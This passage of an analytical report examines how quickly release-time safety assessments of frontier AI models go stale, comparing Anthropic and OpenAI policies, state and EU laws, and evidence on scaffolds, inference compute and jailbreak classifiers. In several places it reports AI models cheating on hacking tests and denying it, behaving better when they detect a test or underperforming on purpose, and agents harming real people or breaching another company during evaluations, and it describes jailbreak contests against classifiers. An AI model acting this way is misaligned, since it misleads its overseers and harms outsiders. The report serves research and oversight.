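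The Nimrod safety case was a paperwork exercise from its first version, so frequent updating is not the root of the problem, though it could make it worse. People who have to approve a long document every month will soon approve it without reading it, much as the train drivers cancel the buzzer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists too many alerts, out-of-date information and badly chosen limits among the ways monitoring fails.

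A developer can reduce this risk by checking a small number of indicators often and rewriting the case only when one of them crosses its limit. If a change turns out to be harmless, a dated sentence explaining why is enough. Re-evaluation, however frequent, is useful only if some results would lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Whether slower industries are a useful guide

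A ten-year review cycle would be useless for AI models, which developers often retire within two or three years. Model weights also don't age as a reactor does. But many of the changes that affect a model's safety come from outsiders who may keep them secret, whereas a reactor's operator makes most of the changes to it and knows about them.

Supporters of continuous re-evaluation can reply that if safety cases go out of date even in slow industries, AI developers have more reason to revise theirs. They are right that revision is needed, but this doesn't show that anyone can do it fast enough. The outside review by Barrett and colleagues took three months, most of the four-month period for which DeepMind had extended its safety case to new models.

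The comparison with self-driving cars has another weakness. A fleet of cars produces many small faults for every serious accident, which provides plenty of data for safety indicators. The disasters that frontier AI safety cases are meant to rule out are extremely rare, and attackers have good reason to hide their failed attempts. An AI developer can still count refusals and known jailbreaks in its logs, but to measure what the model can do, it needs to run fresh tests with methods at least as good as the attackers'.

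## The case for scheduled reviews with triggers, and the rules now in force

Good tests need skilled people and can take weeks, so a developer with several models on the market would struggle to run them all constantly. The middle position is a full assessment before release, followed by reviews on set dates and after named triggers. The developer still puts the most effort in before release and relies on a dated record and a safety margin, as with a fixed assessment, but the margin only has to last until the next review. The developer also expects some assumptions to fail and has to watch for those failures, as with continuous re-evaluation.

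Scheduled reviews detect small changes that add up, and triggers allow a faster response to large ones. Suppose the model that solved 20 of 100 hacking exercises gets a review every six months, and an earlier one if a new scaffold raises the score of any similar model by 10 points. Over five months, four small improvements each add 4 points. None of them sets off the trigger, but the model can now solve 36 exercises, and the scheduled review will detect the increase. If one new scaffold instead adds 25 points in the third week, the trigger can start a review within days. With the schedule alone, the developer would not find out for about five months. When reviews happen every six months, the average delay between a change at a random time and the next review is three months.

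A trigger works only if somebody thinks of the event beforehand, notices when it happens and admits that it counts. A scheduled review comes due without any of this, so a company that would rather not know whether its safety case still holds has to break a promise to avoid the review.

Early company policies roughly followed this pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that evaluations typically took place before deployment, during training and after deployment. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies. A model can only trigger an alert if someone is still testing it, so alert thresholds also need scheduled tests.

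### Anthropic's old rule for retesting

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk, in September 2023. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), applied from May 2025 until February 2026 and had an unusually clear rule for retesting. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way, and a model met that standard if it satisfied either of two conditions.

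One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A model met this threshold if it improved as much as it would have with four times the training compute. The other trigger was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of these methods. The policy applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need another assessment even if its weights had not changed.

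The comparison with "the last model" left a possible loophole. If Anthropic assessed a new model in June, the six-month period could arguably restart then for everything it sold, including an older model that nobody had retested.

In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, even allowing for improvements a moderately resourced group could make. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and add stronger safeguards. If neither those safeguards nor a temporary equivalent could be ready in time, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, though it expected this to be rare. The stronger safeguards also needed new approval at least once a year.

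The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy's updates page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

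Anthropic is explaining why it loosened its own rule, so some scepticism is reasonable. But it also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test like that can understate what a model can do, and repeating it every three months would renew confidence in a score that was too low. Anthropic's experience is a good argument against doing a full assessment very often with a small team, but not against a short monthly check that leads to a full assessment only when the score moves.

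### Risk Reports in Anthropic's current policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the retesting rule, among other things. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, whether or not Anthropic has released anything new. The report contains much of what a safety case does: the threat models, the test results for each model, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

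Reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if those models could pose significantly greater risks than the ones in earlier reports, either by sabotaging the company's work or by automating AI research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed so far. Anthropic then has 30 days from that finding to publish, so the model could be in use for some time before the 30 days begin.

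Both events involve a more dangerous model than before. A new scaffold or method of attack that makes an old model more dangerous is not on the list, so it can wait for the next report. Reports may also describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on March 1 that covers its models as of January 30. If somebody releases a powerful scaffold on January 31, the first report that has to take it into account could appear on September 1, seven months later. Anthropic may include more recent information but doesn't promise that it will be complete. It says it introduced the 30-day gap so that it could make the reports thorough without last-minute changes.

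The policy also doesn't say how recent test results must be. Anthropic has to provide evidence for each model, but it can analyse similar models together and could cite a year-old test. So the policy guarantees new written analysis of an old model, but not new tests. It is stronger on safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic promises to assess jailbreaks continually through red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and threat intelligence.

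In each report, Anthropic must also describe important cases in which its safeguards differed from what the previous report said, and what this meant for the level of risk. It must explain how it decided to use new internal models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This is useful because the company has to judge old decisions against new evidence in public, which it wouldn't have to do if it only assessed its next model.

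### Why Anthropic changed course

The main reason Anthropic gives for the rewrite is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". Neither reason has much to do with how quickly test results go out of date, so neither fully explains why Anthropic needed to drop the six-month retesting rule.

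Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They explain that the old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that the new one drops this. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old rules, such a deployment would have looked like a broken promise and attracted a lot of scrutiny. It would probably attract less if Anthropic published a Risk Report that acknowledged the risk was too high but defended the deployment anyway.

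Anthropic also dropped a commitment that resembled a safety case. Under version 2.2 of its policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Williams and Freund note that the new policy only recommends that the industry as a whole make a "strong argument", and at a higher level of capability.

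Williams and Freund still ended up more positive than they began. One reason is that the old thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed them, because admitting it would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause. In any system of triggers, the more burdensome the required response, the more reason the company has to decide that the triggering event hasn't happened. Publishing a Risk Report is less burdensome, so the company may be more candid in it. Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions, and that they had never thought a pause very likely.

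Williams and Freund's strongest criticism is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each report. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic replies that no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to hire such organisations would help to create them.

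In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, to request an outside review. In July, it changed the rule that all staff with regular clearance must see the full reports, and now requires that at least 200 employees see them. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the risk assessments were right.

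The July update also changed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had already revised in April. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without the model's help. Anthropic argues that the trend may continue in that case. This is reasonable, but the threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so Anthropic has in effect changed the conditions for its own review. It recorded the change publicly, as METR's compromise on thresholds would require.

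### When OpenAI reviews a released model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the company's own risk levels and the safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test before release as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is close to the maintained safety case that supporters of continuous re-evaluation want. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish those conditions, so outsiders may not be able to tell when one of them occurs.

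For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. It gives three examples: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The examples don't include a new scaffold built by an outsider, but the general wording could cover one.

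There is also a deadline. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This is weaker than a six-monthly update, because the answer can be no. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

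Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. These tests could work like the short monthly check described earlier, with a bad result leading to a full assessment, but this wording does not commit OpenAI to running them.

The six-monthly decision most likely still applies, although OpenAI has announced further changes since May. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of that document dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. When it launched the Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026)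 had described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the risk levels in both documents may change. But the August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention the Governance Framework, and the six-monthly decision also exists to satisfy European rules that OpenAI doesn't write.

The August announcement did add a new trigger. After concluding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It had previously required this monitoring only for training and evaluation. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. However, the trigger does not lead to a new test of the model.

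### Stricter rules for training than for products

OpenAI's strictest triggers apply to models it is still training. Bu reports that under the company's September 2026 guidelines, the safety case for a training run must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond.

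Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the claims in the safety case. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was also requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

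The Governance Framework's rules for updating the report on a released model include no such veto or automatic pause. Supporters of a fixed assessment would expect this difference, since no customers depend on a model still in training.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Interval | Triggers | Exceptions | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Six months of new elicitation methods | Fourfold effective compute; officer's discretion | Models below both limits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards or withdrawal |
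| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report every three to six months | Much more capable public model; riskier internal model | Internal models that add no significant risk | The same two people; outside review in rare cases | None fixed in advance |
| OpenAI, released models | Decision every six months | Justification seriously undermined | No material change; stronger model within a month; similarly safe or safer | OpenAI, with expert advice where appropriate | New assessment and updated report |
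| OpenAI, training runs | Before starting or continuing a run | New problem that may invalidate the case; unanswered alert | None reported | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Pause of affected runs |

### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to re-evaluate a released model, update its safety policy, report incidents or undergo an audit. Of these, only re-evaluation directly produces new evidence about the model.

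The EU's rules come closest to scheduled reviews with triggers. As part of following the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI has committed to reassess a model when its justification weakens and to consider an update every six months. OpenAI must also review the Governance Framework itself at least once every 12 months, but it could keep that policy up to date without testing any models.

The American state laws concentrate on the other duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Williams and Freund add that the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A company could retest an old model for these reports, but it could also summarise its existing assessments.

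New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A fine that small is unlikely to change what a company does, though the publicity might.

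Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on outside scrutiny. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might notice that a company's evidence about an old model is out of date. But no one has to run a new test for an audit to establish that a company followed its procedures.

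An incident report can be a useful trigger for review even though it comes after something has gone wrong, because an incident with one model may reveal an attack that works on others. None of the duties described here requires a developer to retest its older models after such a report.

### How an old model can escape review

Suppose a developer releases a model in January and a more capable one in July, and keeps selling both. In October, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the older model's score on the hacking exercises from 20 to 55. That model's safety case depends on a score below 50, so it no longer holds.

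Under OpenAI's rules, the older model would probably no longer be among the company's most capable, so the six-monthly decision would not cover it. OpenAI would still have to reassess the model if it had reasonable grounds to think the justification had failed, but somebody would first have to try the new scaffold on a model that most of the company had stopped working on. Under Anthropic's current policy, the next Risk Report would have to include the older model, but the report could rely on January's test. The state laws might not require anything until an attacker used the scaffold to cause an incident.

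The exception for unchanged capabilities has a similar problem. The older model's weights are the same in October as in January, but that doesn't establish that its capabilities are the same, because OpenAI itself holds that a one-time test gives only a lower bound. The only reliable way to find out whether the exception applies is to run the test it would let the company skip.

The Governance Framework gives no reason for the exception for a model due within a month. The likely reason is that evaluators will be busy with the new model, whose report will soon cover much of the same material. That would justify delaying the update by a few weeks, but OpenAI's rule cancels it, and the new model's release can also slip. The new model's report may not cover the old model, which may stay on sale for another year or more. A developer that regularly released a new model just after its six-monthly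 decision could keep using the exception without breaking any rule. OpenAI could easily fix this by postponing the update until the new model is out and requiring it within a set time after that.

The exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" saves work when two models are nearly identical, because a second full assessment would add little. It becomes risky if the comparison model's assessment is out of date. A new scaffold may well improve both models by about the same amount, so they would remain similarly safe even though both had become more dangerous.

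## How quickly release-time assessments go out of date

In the example of the old model, a new scaffold raised the score from 20 to 55 while the weights stayed the same. Researchers have measured gains of about that size on real models, mostly in programming. There is less evidence on how fast safeguards weaken or how knowledge of threats changes. Some assessments also only seem to have gone out of date because their tests were already too weak at release, which better tests could have avoided.

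### Better scaffolds for the same model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these gains. It reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Because researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the equivalent increase in training compute. If a model scores 60% with a technique, and would have needed five times as much training compute to score 60% without it, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

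One of the cases Davidson and colleagues studied is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Anthropic's old policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a single typical technique would have reached that threshold on the tasks it helped with. But many of the gains were limited to a narrow range of tasks. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's published results and didn't have much confidence in any one figure.

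Later experiments kept the same released model and changed the scaffold. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with a simple scaffold. With the best public scaffold, it solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds often include knowledge of the particular test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing test cases, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work. But an attacker who only cares about one kind of target can specialise in the same way.

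In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite its own scaffold. In each round, their program picked an existing version, asked the model to propose and build an improvement, tested the result, and kept the new version if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50% with no change to the model's weights. The hacking example uses the same figures.

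The result is less alarming than it sounds because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple scaffold with two tools. Human engineers got much further with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching 62.2% with the public scaffold. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar rise, from 17% to 53%, but its first score was also low, probably because of a five-minute time limit, and much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. A careful test team would have started well above 20% in both cases and found less to gain later.

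Scaffolds still make a large difference to how well newer models perform. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a Claude Opus model scored 56% with one scaffold and 84% with another on the same general assistant tasks. The researchers had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the evidence was mixed, and among Anthropic's models the gap between scaffolds grew on the harder tasks.

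A scaffold can also make a model look weaker. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested two sizes of a model on writing missing code. A scaffold with a ten-step limit raised the smaller model's score from 6% to 25% but cut the larger one's from 67% to 40%. The model had to find the relevant file itself, and when the limit was raised to 75 steps, the larger model scored 64%. So a low score from retesting an old model with one popular scaffold doesn't show that the model is still weak.

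In the most relevant experiment on hacking, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imagined attacker an open model and only eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. The attacker could allow the model more tries or more steps, refine the prompts, rewrite the scaffold's workflow, or fine-tune a copy of the model on its own successes. The model's score on exercises from a competition for high school students rose by more than 40% in relative terms. In the hacking example, a 40% rise would take the model's score from 20% to 28%, which uses up about a quarter of the margin.

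Wei and colleagues did not allow any outside help, so a real attacker might do better. But their final test had only 36 exercises, and many real targets don't allow unlimited retries. For example, a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

### More computing power per answer

Using more compute on each answer requires no new invention. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models work far longer than usual and submit answers repeatedly. They measured compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Six models took the five tests below, and the gains are averages across them.

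| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
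| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages combine models with very different results, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where a much longer attempt hardly helped.

Hacking is near the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on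 Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points in the hacking example, the model needs six doublings, or 64 times the original budget, to get from 20% to 50%. That expense would stop a hobbyist using an expensive model, but it might not stop a criminal group if the original attempts cost a few cents each.

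Most of these gains were available on the day of release to an attacker with enough money. The experiments therefore show how far a low-budget test can understate a model's ability, but they don't measure how fast that ability changes. This strengthens the case for a fixed assessment, because a developer can avoid much of the error by testing with large budgets and several scaffolds before release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of one number. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, reviewers can see that the tests haven't reached the model's limit.

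None of these studies tracked a released model month by month using the best methods available at each date. A developer would need those measurements to set an expiry date for a release-time assessment, but no one seems to have made them.

### Safeguards under continued testing

People are actively trying to defeat the safeguards on the most capable models. In a May 2025 report on new protections against the misuse of its models for weapons, Anthropic acknowledged that the effectiveness of these protections might change over time.

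The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a model protected by an early version in a public contest. Four teams got through all eight levels. Anthropic then built a cheaper and stronger version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, no attempt got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. A company can replace its classifiers without retraining the model, so resistance can improve after release as well as decline.

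Both results depend on how good the attackers were. In October 2026, Anthropic reported comparing an automated system for attacking its classifiers with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The bounties ran from April 20 to September 11 and covered biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

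The comparison weakens any safety case that relied on the bounties, even though the classifiers were no worse than before. In September, a developer could have written that months of paid attempts had found only limited weaknesses. By October, the same developer knew that a machine could find more in two days, and had to assume that a well-funded attacker might build a similar one. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers failed outright, because Anthropic reported which attacks did better but not how much dangerous information they extracted. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and hadn't yet published the details.

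Testing over a longer period can also find different problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained collaboration with American and British government testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. This is plausible, since the testers had time to learn how the system worked.

Safeguards vary a lot between companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. One round of tests can't show a trend, but repeating it would usefully measure how safeguards weaken over time, because the price of a successful attack can be compared across dates.

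Some safeguards fail without any attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors, who had around 133 million exchanges with the models. More testing of the classifiers would not have found this, because the classifiers worked whenever they were on. The mistake was to assume they were on for everyone outside the company, and Anthropic could only discover it by checking who had which settings.

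### What a trial with 153 novices found

New knowledge about threats can show that an old assessment was too pessimistic, as well as too optimistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial, is the best example of too much pessimism. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, raising concerns that they could help a beginner make a virus. The trial tested whether using a model helped beginners do better in a real laboratory.

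The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and divided them at random. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

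The main measure was whether people finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with models did better at growing cells, 69% against 55%, and usually got further through the steps of each task even if they didn't finish. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

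This is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without a model and 40% with one, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the participants, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%.

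The trial is also better evidence about an average beginner than about a capable attacker. Participants got four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do the steps separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

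The most recent models in the trial dated from August 2025, so the trial didn't measure how much newer ones help. It still gives a reason to be careful with written tests. The participants' models did well on such tests, as gpt-oss and its rivals now do on SecureBio's pathogen test, but they made little measurable difference in the lab. A developer can therefore cite the trial to argue that high scores alone don't prove danger, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that a late-2026 model is safe, because both the models and people's skill in using them have changed. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on continuing tests with real people.

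An earlier, smaller study supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave beginners some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### Findings that raise the estimate

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend. These gains come from new models and don't show that any old model became more capable, but they matter for an old safety case if it assumed that defenders would have a certain amount of time to prepare.

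Open models have also been catching up. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. As open models improve, attackers in general become more dangerous, but an older closed model adds less to what they could already do with a model they can download. The older model's safety case therefore gets weaker if it is about total risk and stronger if it is about added risk, although, as with Beam, small additions can still add up.

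Sometimes the developer changes the danger threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to follow the threat more closely. Evaluators then have to compare old results with the new threshold.

### When the test itself becomes misleading

If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the result overstates how well it usually behaves. If the weights stay the same, this error was there from the start, but evaluators may discover it only later, when they build a more realistic test. The error affects tests of what a model tends to do more than tests of what it can do, although a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

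*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests look more like ordinary use. An "auditor" writes the user's messages and simulates the results of any tools. A grader then judges the auditor's material, without giving credit or blame for how the tested model behaved. This is sensible because otherwise a model's good behaviour could raise the score of an obviously artificial test. A developer could also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

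Cheating distorts scores in a different direction, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer looks better at hacking than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. For a safety case based on inability, this error is on the cautious side, but it makes comparisons over time unreliable. If evaluators close the loophole and the score falls from 30% to 20%, someone could mistake the fix for a drop in risk.

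Leaked tasks cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues think that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many models, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Tasks that leak after a model's release can't get into its weights, but the model can still look them up if its scaffold includes a web browser. A score from before the leak would then be more trustworthy than a new one.

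Tests can also become too easy to measure further improvement. AISI's hacking tasks include six that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the best models can handle. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Once a model scores close to 100%, retesting it with a better scaffold will show no change, even if it has become more dangerous. A developer who gets the same score twice therefore needs to check that the test still had room for a higher one.

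Testing conditions can change too. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had used their internet access during a hacking evaluation to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that most testing resumed around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. These are good precautions, but an attacker has no such limits. An agent that could search the web in July but can't in October may score lower with the same weights. A fair comparison with a new model would require retesting the old one, as OpenAI did after correcting ProtocolQA.

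### From a monthly gain to an expiry date

If the hacking score starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points a month, it will reach the 50% limit after six months. At a three-month review, the score would be 35%, but an annual review would come six months after the score had reached the limit.

Both the 5-point rate and the assumption that it stays constant are hypothetical. Gains may slow as people use up the easy improvements. If the gain is 5 points in the first month and each later gain is four-fifths of the one before, all future gains add up to 25 points. The score then approaches 45% and never reaches the limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers some support for this pattern. On a public coding test, the benefit of each extra round of revision shrank towards zero, although the remaining problems were also harder. The paper argues that a model with frozen weights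 has a ceiling, but that rewriting the scaffold can still change what the model does before reaching it. However, nobody knows at release whether the ceiling is 45% or 80%.

Gains may also come in jumps, because people publish a new scaffold all at once. Progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine was uneven. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* notes that the path to the best version sometimes went through versions worse than their predecessors. According to the Hugging Face page for *Darwin Godel Machine*, one version that scored 40.5% descended from one that scored 23.3%.

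Suppose the score rises only when somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 30 points, and that such scaffolds appear at random, on average once every six months. The long-run average is still 5 points a month. But there is a 15% chance that the first scaffold appears within a month of release, a 37% chance that none has appeared after six months, and a 14% chance that none has appeared after a year. The safety case might therefore fail almost immediately or last for more than a year, and we can't tell which from the average rate.

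A jump can also affect several models at once. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23% to 33%, according to the same Hugging Face page. Separate assessments of those models with the simple scaffold would have gone out of date on the same day, by very different amounts.

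## What accounting research found about stale valuations

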